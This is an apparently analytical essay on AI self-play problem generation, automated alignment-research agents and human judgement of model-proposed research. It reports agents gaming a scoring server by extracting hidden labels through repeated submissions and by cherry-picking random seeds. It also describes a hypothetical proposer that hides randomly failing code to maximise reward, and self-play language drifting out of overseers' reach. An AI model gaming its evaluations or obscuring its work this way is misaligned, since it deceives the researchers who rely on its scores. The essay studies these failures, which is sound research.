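A 32-billion-parameter model explores a repository, finds out how to run its tests, and damages the code. It then removes or weakens some tests so that the remaining ones don't reveal the bug. The system confirms that the damage makes tests fail, and that undoing the change to any one file makes at least one of those tests pass again. The same model then acts as the solver, using the damaged code and the missing tests to try to make all the tests pass. If a repair fails, the resulting code becomes a new bug for another attempt.

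The model's score rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it scored higher than a version that practised on issues and tests written or selected by people. It also improved at fixing bugs described in ordinary language, although it had seen no such descriptions during self-play.

The researchers still had to tell the model what a good bug looks like. When they just asked it to introduce one, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. It did better when they told it to delete substantial pieces of code, and better still when some of the bugs came from undoing past changes to the project. The model was already rewarded for bugs that passed the basic checks, and adding a reward for bugs of the right difficulty helped very little.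 Wei and colleagues suspect that the model can't learn much about how to write a better bug from a single noisy number.

Each of these systems replaces the human labeller with another check, which is a Python interpreter in *Absolute Zero*, a majority vote in *R-Zero* and a test suite here. Wei and colleagues also describe SPICE, which bases its problems on a large collection of text and outperforms methods without such a source. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the proposer writes optimisation problems, and a standard solving program finds the best value.

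More recent systems extend the method. *Agent0* gives the models tools, *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the proposer and solver, and *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended writing. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) highlights what it calls the data gate, the rule that decides which proposed problems enter training. When Huang and colleagues removed such a rule from *R-Zero*, its average score on general reasoning fell from 31.15 to 26.69, barely above where the model started.

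### Theorems that are hard and useless

In theorem proving, a proof checker can confirm every answer, so bad labels aren't a concern. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) show in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that the problems a model writes can still get worse. They started with 3,323 theorems stated in Lean and a 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. For each theorem the solver hadn't yet proved, a proposer wrote a simpler, related one for the solver to practise on.

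At first the researchers rewarded the proposer based only on how often the solver succeeded. After the solver had made about four million attempts, the proposer was producing many more solvable problems, but they had become long and convoluted. Over 80% of them ended in a claim that at least one of several things is true, compared with fewer than 10% of the original theorems. The average conclusion was nearly ten times as long.

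Suppose a theorem states that a certain number is even, or a certain triangle has a right angle, or a certain sum is less than 50. It can earn a reward because the solver has to find out which part it can prove, and will sometimes fail. But nobody wants to know whether at least one of three unrelated things is true, and proving such theorems did little to help the solver with the original ones.

Bailey and colleagues fixed this by adding a third role, the Guide, which is a copy of the same model. It scores each new theorem on three things: how relevant it is to the target, from 0 to 5; how complex its conclusion is, from 0 to 4; and whether it contains assumptions it doesn't need, 0 or 1. The Guide's reward is:

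relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

This becomes 0 if the complexity is 3 or 4. The proposer's reward is the Guide's reward multiplied by 1 − s, as long as the solver sometimes succeeds and the problem isn't among the easiest 30%. A theorem with relevance 4, complexity 1 and no unnecessary assumptions gets 6 from the Guide. If the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the proposer's reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5, out of a possible 7.

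With the Guide, the new theorems stayed about as short and simple as the originals. The solver also proved slightly more of the target theorems at every point in training. Bailey and colleagues estimate that, with unlimited training, the solver would prove 67.1% of the targets with the Guide and 65.5% without it. These estimates can vary by about 1.1 percentage points.

Self-play as a whole made a bigger difference. After 6.3 million attempts, the small model had proved more of the targets than a version with 671 billion parameters that got four tries at each. Self-play also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved, though self-play ran for twice as long.

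Training the proposer helped here too. When Bailey and colleagues kept it fixed, the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the proposer could write and ran out of useful practice. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof also uses a fixed model to write practice problems.

### Winning without teaching anything

Wei and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable proposer could earn the highest possible reward while the solver learns nothing. It could add code that fails at random 80% of the time, then make the program so confusing that the solver can't find the added code. The solver would succeed about 20% of the time however good it became at ordinary repairs, which is close to the rate that gives the proposer the most reward. The researchers don't report seeing this happen, and a model might need to understand its own training to discover the strategy.

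A simpler strategy is to keep making one kind of problem harder. If long multiplication is difficult for the solver, the proposer can add digits whenever the solver improves. It can also chain unrelated problems together. If the solver gets each of three problems right 60% of the time, it will get all three right only about 22% of the time. The chain contains nothing new to learn, even though its difficulty looks ideal. A proposer that uses these strategies will keep getting rewarded for a narrow set of problems while ignoring everything else.

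The suggested remedy is to base the problems on large and varied real data, and to keep the proposer close to its original instructions. This may work, but it means stopping the proposer before it gets too good at what training rewards. Relying on real data also makes self-play a less promising way to get beyond human ideas, because the variety comes from code and documents that people wrote.

Wei and colleagues also doubt that long self-play would preserve ordinary language. Two roles that communicate mainly with each other need not stay understandable to anyone else, just as a close-knit team of programmers can end up speaking in acronyms. An overseer might then be unable to read the problems a system had set itself.

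### Surprising to whom?

The systems described so far define a good problem by its effect on a solver. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives a broader definition, in which a person can take the solver's place. Under this definition, a system is open-ended if the things it produces, such as research papers, Go strategies or mathematical problems, are both novel and learnable for a particular observer.

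The observer tries to predict what the system will produce. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items, and let E be the average over any randomness.

- **Novelty:** for every t and every later T, there is some T′ after T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict is still to come.
- **Learnability:** whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the earlier items makes a later item easier to predict.

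A student who has read a laboratory's first ten papers might predict paper 20 with an error of 5 and paper 40 with an error of 8. The papers are novel because the later ones are harder to predict. If reading up to paper 30 reduces the student's error for paper 40 to 6, the papers are also learnable.

A television showing static isn't open-ended, because a viewer soon learns all there is to learn about the static. One that keeps switching to unrelated channels isn't open-ended either, because although each channel is new, the earlier ones don't help the viewer predict it.

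The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find the designs novel but couldn't learn from them, a human engineer could find them novel and learn from them, and a superintelligent alien might find nothing new. A Go program that keeps improving will eventually stop being open-ended for an average player, who can no longer learn from its play, even if experts still can.

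An overseer who can't keep up may find deep mathematics and elaborate nonsense equally unpredictable, and reading more of either won't help. The overseer's failure to learn doesn't show whether the system has gone beyond them or has started producing the equivalent of random channels. Hughes and colleagues allow an AI system to act as the observer, even of itself, so a more capable model might be able to tell the difference. People would then have to rely on that model's judgement without being able to check it.

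Hughes and colleagues conclude that developers should build systems that help human observers keep up with them. For example, they suggest designing systems whose goal is to teach people. They also want such systems to point out unexpected results that might be important, since people can't look through everything. They see this as necessary for usefulness as well as safety, because a system exploring all of mathematics might otherwise get lost in obscure theorems.

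The observer decides which features of an item are worth predicting, so the definition doesn't explain what makes something important. A research student ignores a paper's font and studies its method, and so finds the method interesting. A laboratory that endlessly invented new typography would be open-ended for an observer who cared only about fonts.

An open-ended system won't necessarily explore everything that matters either, and can miss an obvious weakness through years of surprising and instructive play. Hughes and colleagues note that researchers have beaten copies of AlphaZero with strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn.

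### Difficult problems and important ones

In the 1840s the physician Ignaz Semmelweis asked whether fewer women would die after giving birth if doctors disinfected their hands. The question was extremely important and easy to answer by counting deaths in the hospital's records before and after the change, but most of his colleagues hadn't thought to ask it. Multiplying two 400-digit numbers by hand is much harder, and usually nobody needs the result.

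*Absolute Zero* and *R-Zero* give the proposer no reward for a question the solver always answers correctly, however much the answer matters. *Absolute Zero* also gives no reward for an important open problem that the solver never solves. This is sensible when choosing practice material, because the solver wouldn't learn much from either. But these rewards would undervalue some important research questions, because research often consists of noticing an easy question that everyone has overlooked, or working on one that nobody can answer yet.

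The results show that models can write problems with checkable answers, and that other models improve by practising on them. The researchers measured the improvement on benchmarks that people had written. They didn't ask whether the problems were worth solving for their own sake, and most aren't. For example, when Wei and colleagues' model repairs a bug that it planted, it only returns the software to its earlier state.

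People also made more of the choices than phrases like "zero data" suggest. They chose Python programs for *Absolute Zero* to practise on, and they asked the proposer in *R-Zero* for competition mathematics problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. Running Python shows what a program returns, and Lean can confirm that a theorem follows, but neither can establish whether the result matters.

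Simply asking for interesting problems hasn't worked very well. In one experiment, Bailey and colleagues stopped showing the proposer the target theorems and asked instead for theorems that were "interesting and mathematically meaningful". The proposer wrote plenty of difficult ones, but practising on them was no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. The reward still depended only on difficulty, and the researchers measured progress on targets the proposer couldn't see, so the experiment doesn't fairly test whether a model can recognise what is interesting. It does show that asking a model for interesting problems won't do much if training rewards something else.

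Some researchers have tried to reward interest more directly. Hughes and colleagues discuss OMNI, which uses language models to choose tasks that people would probably find interesting. They argue that these models have absorbed human ideas of what is interesting from their training text. This could filter out much pointless work, such as the theorems about three unrelated things. But a model that predicts what people find interesting would probably have sided with Semmelweis's colleagues, who mostly rejected his work. It is likely to be least reliable for problems whose importance people haven't yet recognised, which are the ones an overseer most needs help with. People could also make the choices themselves, as users of the website Picbreeder did when they guided the evolution of images by picking the ones they liked, but this limits the system to directions people are able to judge.

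*CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the proposer for the direction in which a problem moves the solver, instead of for the problem's difficulty. This should help avoid hard problems that don't lead to useful progress, but the reward still measures a problem's value by its effect on the solver.

The Guide comes closest to rewarding importance, because it scores a theorem by how much it would help with another one that people want proved. Much of what makes a problem important is its usefulness for something else. If models can work backwards from a goal to the questions that would help achieve it, people might need to supply only the goals. Bailey and colleagues' results give this some support, since the solver proved theorems that it hadn't managed with ordinary training. They also found that the solver practised on more of the problems related to a theorem as it got closer to proving that theorem,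 but this could simply be because it was getting better at that kind of mathematics.

People chose the goals in this experiment, which were thousands of precisely stated theorems that Lean could check. The researchers also used their own taste to shape the Guide. They read the problems from a long trial run and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they found, which they could do because they could see that the problems were bad. They expect that harder targets will need a Guide that learns what makes a practice problem useful, perhaps from which problems led quickly to a proof.

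Relevance is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. Hughes and colleagues cite an argument by Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who study open-ended search, that the stepping stones to an ambitious goal often look nothing like the goal. A Guide that favours theorems resembling the target may therefore reject a dissimilar theorem that would have led to a proof. In Lean, researchers can check for this by trying a different Guide and counting how many theorems the solver proves. If the target were to make sure that a new AI system is safe, a Guide could still score every question for relevance, but researchers would have no reliable count for checking those scores.

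## Who has chosen the problems in AI-run research so far?

Models in self-play write problems mainly for practice. AI agents now also do research whose results people want to use, and the published accounts often show who chose the agents' problems. One of the fullest accounts is of agents that studied weak-to-strong supervision.

### Nine agents and one score

Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem that Burns and colleagues had posed in 2023, and published the results in April 2026 as *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. People had already defined this problem by choosing a weak supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters, a strong student with 4 billion, and performance gap recovered (PGR) as the measure of success. They had also chosen the main dataset, in which a model has to say which of two chat replies people prefer. Each agent had its own workspace and could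 share findings and code with the others. The agents never had direct access to the true labels, but they could send predictions to a remote server as often as they liked and receive a PGR for each submission.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of agent time that cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. The result shows that a lab can buy a lot of this kind of research at that rate. It isn't evidence that an agent is better than a researcher hour for hour, because the agents had about seven times as many working hours, assuming the two people worked eight-hour days.

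Many of the agents' methods are easy to follow once someone explains them. One method, which reached a PGR of 0.93, relied on the fact that a verdict on which of two replies is better shouldn't depend on which comes first. If the student gives reply A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first, it should still give A 70% when A comes second. The method rewarded the student for consistent and confident verdicts, and it could measure consistency and confidence without labels. According to Wen and colleagues, the agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail.

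The researchers then applied the two best-performing methods to new datasets, where the student judged whether solutions to mathematics or programming problems were correct. They let the agents' settings change but kept the methods fixed. Anthropic reports that the best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline on code. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code, because it relied on the student's initial guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

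A trial with Claude Sonnet 4, in the system Anthropic uses to train its own models, gave an improvement of half a point, which could easily be chance. In its summary, Anthropic calls the method used in this trial the agents' most effective, but according to the technical report it was one that had scored 0.78 on the chat data. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out the large model's opinions badly, since they asked it only for a one-letter choice between two replies. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were found on. A near-perfect PGR on one dataset therefore does not show that a method will work with other models or data.

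### A hint about where to look

The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague suggestion to start from, such as trying interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight than others. The agents came up with the specific ideas and experiments themselves.

Nine more agents worked on the same problem without suggestions. They improved more slowly and ended at almost three times the human baseline, well short of 0.97. To see why, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families and measured how widely the agents were spread, using Shannon entropy:

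H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. Nine agents on nine different families give an entropy of 3.2 bits, three groups of three give 1.6, and nine agents on one family give 0. Without suggestions, the entropy fell quickly as the agents converged on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions.

So a few vague words from people made a large difference, but more detailed help was harmful. In earlier trials, agents did worse when the researchers made them follow a fixed sequence of steps from proposal to full experiment. Without that sequence, they ran quick tests of an idea's main assumption before committing to it. Giving agents a long list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance also led to much worse results. Most of the ideas fell into the same few kinds, and many that sounded principled didn't work.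 The agents were evidently much better at choosing what to try when they could see how the last attempt had gone.

In the same trials, when agents had to query a database of one another's findings, they searched by keyword and got back what they had thought to look for. When the researchers instead copied all the findings into each agent's workspace, the agents browsed them and came across useful results they would not have known to search for.

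### High scores for the wrong problem

The agents also found ways to raise the score without weak-to-strong supervision. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and told the student to pick that answer. On code, agents wrote tests and ran the programs to see which worked. They also grouped the programs by which model had probably written them, and worked out which groups contained more correct ones.

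In another trick, agents recovered the hidden labels from the server by submitting their predictions, changing the answer to one question, and submitting them again. If the PGR rose, the new answer was right. They did this for the five questions they were least sure about. Other agents trained many copies of a model that differed only in their random starting conditions, kept the one that happened to score best, and used it to train the next generation.

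None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only if the limit was extremely strict, at around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used these tricks. The researchers couldn't have listed the tricks beforehand, but they recognised each one as cheating when they saw it because they knew what the score was meant to measure.

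### When ideas are cheap

Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations, which requires finding a measure that agents can optimise for hundreds of hours without overfitting to it. In this report's terms, posing the task becomes the scarce skill. It also gets harder, because a rough measure that is good enough for two honest colleagues may fail when nine agents optimise it without tiring.

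The researchers are less worried that models lack "research taste", the sense of which ideas are likely to work. They suggest that many varied attempts may make up for it. This is plausible when a server can score every attempt, because the scores show which ideas work. It is much less plausible for deciding what to study, because no server scores the choice of problem. Their experiment can't settle the matter, because the agents didn't choose their problem.

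The researchers also expect "alien science", in which agents find results that people would not have thought of and can't easily verify. One of the stranger methods so far, which reached 0.75, keeps a training example if it has the same weak label as examples that the student represents similarly and passes a few other tests of fit. This method is not hard to understand, and the researchers say that understanding the agents' solutions took them far less time than inventing them would have. They expect solutions to become harder to understand if training rewards only results, and suggest also training agents to be legible.

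Anthropic suggests that if agents discovered weak-to-strong methods that worked across many subjects, developers could use them to train models on fuzzier tasks, and it gives Claude's ability to scope research projects as an example. Scoping a project means deciding what to investigate and what to leave aside, which is a large part of posing a problem.

Anthropic doesn't describe how this would work, but the standard experiment suggests one version. A weak supervisor would read pairs of project plans and mark the better one, and a strong student would train on those marks. If the student learned to rank plans better than its supervisor did, it could rank plans of its own. But nobody has an answer key for project plans against which to check the rankings.

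A lab could compare two research plans by having agents carry out both and seeing which got further. At the April price of $18,000 a project, comparing a hundred pairs would cost $3.6 million, which a large lab could afford. But this works only if both plans aim at the same measurable result. It could show which of two plans for raising PGR was better, but not whether the lab should have been studying honesty instead.

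### Ten failures from a list

In an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten kinds of misbehaviour to fix in small open models, one kind at a time. The human researchers chose failures that were widely studied and that a deployed model might show, such as deception, sycophancy and leaking private information. They also chose three to five benchmarks for each failure. On each benchmark, they measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the training closed, a measure similar to PGR.

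The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score 0, although its ordinary average would be 53%. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

After up to 48 hours, the best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking). For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the gains didn't carry over when agents optimised for a single benchmark, which means much of the success depended on people having chosen several good benchmarks.

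Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Anthropic also doesn't treat it as a direct comparison.

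A more revealing test varied who set the direction. In 30 runs, the agents had to try a researcher's idea faithfully before moving on, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. The results were similar, and giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

Suggestions mattered a great deal in April, which seems to conflict with this result. But the April suggestions were vague and steered the agents in different directions, whereas the August ones were complete proposals. The August agents used a newer model and began with a survey of earlier research, prepared by four other agents. In a single test on sycophancy, removing that survey reduced the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. How widely the agents explored also made no clear difference in August. In both studies, agents didn't need a person to tell them which method to use.

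Even so, the agents' choices weren't very independent of people's. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one published technique, and for power seeking, 95% belonged to one family. When the researchers accepted only methods that a model judged novel, the winning methods were more original than the human proposals and scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In open-ended audits, though, the novel method was much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

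The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of it consisted of resubmitting an unchanged method to get a better score by chance. They warn that their agents weren't trying hard to hide what they did, and that more determined cheating could be harder to catch.

In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. A weaker model can evidently do useful work on a stronger one when someone supplies the list of failures, but nobody measured failures that weren't on the list.

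Chen and colleagues name this as a weakness of the approach. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they seemed too minor in earlier models to test, so the agents have "nothing to hill-climb against". One remedy they propose is to partly automate the choice of problem by training a model to forecast which failures the next generation of AI will show. It would be trained to predict each past generation's failures from what was known about the generation before. Another tool would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test.

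The forecaster could be valuable, since its predictions might lead people to look for a failure before it happened. But its training data would consist of failures that people had noticed and named, so it would probably be best at predicting new versions of those. It could not learn about failures that everyone had missed, because there would be no record of them.

### What it means for Claude to lead

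These experiments used problems chosen to suit automation. Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its everyday AI research Claude does. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposes that labs regularly publish such measurements, along with figures on oversight and computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from 1% in March, and collaborated on more than 90% (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, Reuters, 2026). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

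"Leads" is a rating from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI has automated each one, from 0 to 5. At level 3, "collaborates", AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, "leads", it does most of the task from a "high-level ask", while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. At level 5, it works autonomously, with little or no human involvement. Anthropic said that Claude had not reached this level in any of the work measured.

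A researcher might ask Claude to find out why a training run keeps failing. If Claude reads the logs, forms a theory, tests it and writes a fix that the researcher approves, Claude has led the task, but the researcher posed it. The 26% therefore doesn't measure the share of problems that Claude chose. It may include some such choices, because Epoch AI's list also covers decisions that take judgement, such as whether to scale up a particular training recipe. Epoch AI adds that AI systems might eventually make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, in which case a list of human tasks wouldn't cover it.

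Ordinary programming shows a similar division of labour. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool up to April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most decisions about what to do and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction.

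Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) separates the engineering of a new model from the research behind it. There is some evidence that models are getting better at the small choices within a project. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment that compared Claude's and researchers' choices of what to do next at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. But according to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, these were points where the researcher then took a wrong turn. Claude would probably have won less often where the researcher had chosen well. BeInCrypto also reports Anthropic's caution that Claude hasn't yet shown the taste to choose which problems matter most.

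The evaluation group METR studied the same company from August to October 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping human researchers. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though staff saw "signs of life". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily examine the basis for these conclusions.

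### Famous questions with new answers

AI's best-known discoveries of 2026 answered questions people had long been asking. Bernhard Riemann posed the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, in 1859. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

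The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read, but Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). As with Fermat's Last Theorem, people could pose the problem and rely on a computer to check the answer. After more than a century and a half of attempts, they also already knew it was worth solving.

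OpenAI's run of October 2026 used more problems, but they still came from outside the model. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), an unreleased model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, a little over 9%. *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proofs, which leaves roughly 400 for people to check. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error.

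The model may have made some choices itself in this run. A manuscript that reports progress on an open problem proves less than the full result, such as a special case, and someone has to decide which lesser result is worth stating. If the model did that, it was posing a problem in a small way. Readers could still tell fairly well from the original question why the result might matter.

Later that month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is about how long it takes to solve 3-SAT. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n variables can each be made true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves at most three variables. The hypothesis was that the time needed grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c greater than 0. The refutation gives a method whose time grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every c greater than 0, and it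 came with a Lean proof.

Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and says that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. But 3-SAT was already one of the most studied problems in computer science, so the model didn't have to discover that it was important. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

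### A discovery without a question

A finding in biology fits this pattern less well. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. The agents, or the people directing them, had to notice a pattern in the data and decide that it deserved attention, because no biologist had set this as an open problem with an agreed form of answer.

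There was also no equivalent of Lean to check the result. Comparing DNA sequences can show that a system is unfamiliar, but its importance depends largely on what it does, and finding that out takes laboratory work. In early October, the system's function was still unknown. People could recognise that it might be important, because CRISPR had been, but they couldn't yet tell whether it was.

It is also unclear how much of the choice was Claude's. In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic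 told the *New York Times*, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that Claude doesn't train on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them.

This may be the closest an AI system has come to choosing a problem that experts then judged worthwhile. Mestre's complaint is evidence that the problem was a good one, because specialists had already been working on it. But it also makes it hard to tell whether the AI chose the problem, since the agents may have been led to a topic that people had chosen. A full record of the search could help settle this by showing when the enzyme system first came up and whether a person had mentioned it beforehand. Wen and colleagues point out that automated researchers routinely produce such records, including every dead end.

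Clearer cases are hard to find, but that is only weak evidence that models can't choose good problems. Labs have mostly given them problems to solve. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would also make the news because readers already know the question, whereas a model that answered a good question of its own would have to persuade people that the question mattered before they took an interest in the answer.

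## Can people recognise a good problem or solution that a model proposes?

When a model chooses its own problem, someone still has to decide whether the problem is worth solving. If people could reliably recognise good proposals, they could let models pose most of the problems. Researchers have tested whether people can do this by having experts rate ideas from models and from people, then having other experts carry out some of the ideas.

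### Rating ideas on paper

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 natural language processing researchers to write one idea each. Each idea had to propose a new way of prompting a language model, on one of seven topics such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy. For each human idea, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced one on the same topic. A model rewrote all the ideas in the same style, and in a small check, experts who tried to tell the human ideas from the agent's did no better than guessing.

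A panel of 79 researchers then reviewed the ideas without knowing where they came from. On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The overall scores were much closer, at 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ideas. The human ideas may not have been the writers' best, since 37 of the 49 writers came up with theirs on the spot.

The reviewers often disagreed. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half agreed. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. By the same measure, reviewers of finished papers on language models at a major conference agreed 71.9% of the time. Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting they found an idea (0.85) but barely with how feasible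 they thought it was (0.10). Model judges were no better, and the best matched the reviewers' ranking only 53.3% of the time.

Of the 4,000 ideas the agent generated on each topic, only about 200 were distinct. An overseer who asks a model for thousands of proposals may therefore have far fewer distinct ones to choose from.

### A hundred hours later

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned idea. Of these ideas, 19 came from humans and 24 from the AI agent. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each. They could change details of the experiments but not the central method, and each wrote a short paper. A new panel of 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the results.

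| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell by one to two points on every measure, significantly more than scores for the human ideas did. The AI ideas' final scores were slightly lower than the human ideas', but there were so few projects that this difference could be due to chance.

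Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that a method would work. Once they could see the experiments, they noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and high computing costs. One AI proposal had excited reviewers partly because native speakers of several languages were to rate a model's answers. The researcher who carried it out had a model rate the answers instead, and a later reviewer called this a weakness. Researchers made the same substitution in five other AI ideas, but leaving out all six doesn't change the overall result. Another AI proposal included tests on a dataset that doesn't exist.

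An idea's overall score before it was carried out poorly predicted its score afterwards, with a correlation of 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. An overseer who chose projects by the early scores would have favoured the AI ideas, whose advantage disappeared once they were carried out.

A stricter second panel can't fully explain the drop, because the human ideas kept nearly the same scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness. The AI ideas' novelty scores also fell, which is odd because their central methods hadn't changed. Perhaps the proposals had made familiar methods sound new, or disappointing results made reviewers rate everything else lower.

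These results are better evidence of how well people judge an approach than of how well they judge a problem, because Si and colleagues had chosen the seven topics and a good question can still have a disappointing answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also several generations old. Proposals from newer models may hold up better, but they may also be more persuasive, and reviewers who see only the proposal would find it hard to tell whether it was better or only more persuasive.

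### Questions nobody has answered

One way to find problems worth solving is to look for questions that people have asked and nobody has answered. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 of these from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They started with about three million unanswered questions and kept those that were at least two years old and had enough views and votes. Models then discarded questions that were unclear or too easy, or that had no objective answer, and people reviewed many of the rest.

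Since there is no answer key, models called validators filter the answers before experts see them. A validator checks each answer for factual and logical errors. It also tries to infer the question from the answer alone, then compares its guess with the real question. Stricter validators repeat each check several times and accept an answer only if it passes every time.

Nie and colleagues tested how well this works by running validators on 500 answers to difficult exam questions whose correct answers were already known. Of the 500 answers, 65 (13%) were right. The most precise validator passed 40 answers, of which 16 were right. An answer that passed was therefore about three times as likely to be right as one chosen at random, but the validator rejected 49 of the 65 right answers. Its accuracy was 85.4%, lower than the 87% it would have scored by rejecting every answer.

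The researchers also found that as models improved, their ability to judge answers grew faster than their ability to produce them. This gives some support to the disputed view that checking is easier than producing. But simple validators overrated answers from their own model or from other models by the same company, and a model that answered more questions correctly wasn't always the better judge.

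Answers to 144 of the unsolved questions passed validation. Experts or the original askers checked 91 of these and accepted only 10. Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist, which the validator did not detect. The team lacked the expertise to check the other 53. Current models would probably answer many more of the questions, but that would also give experts more to check.

These experts only had to recognise the solution. People had already posed the problems as questions, and readers' votes on those questions were evidence that others wanted answers. A question that a model generated itself would have no votes.

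### Models that predict which research will succeed

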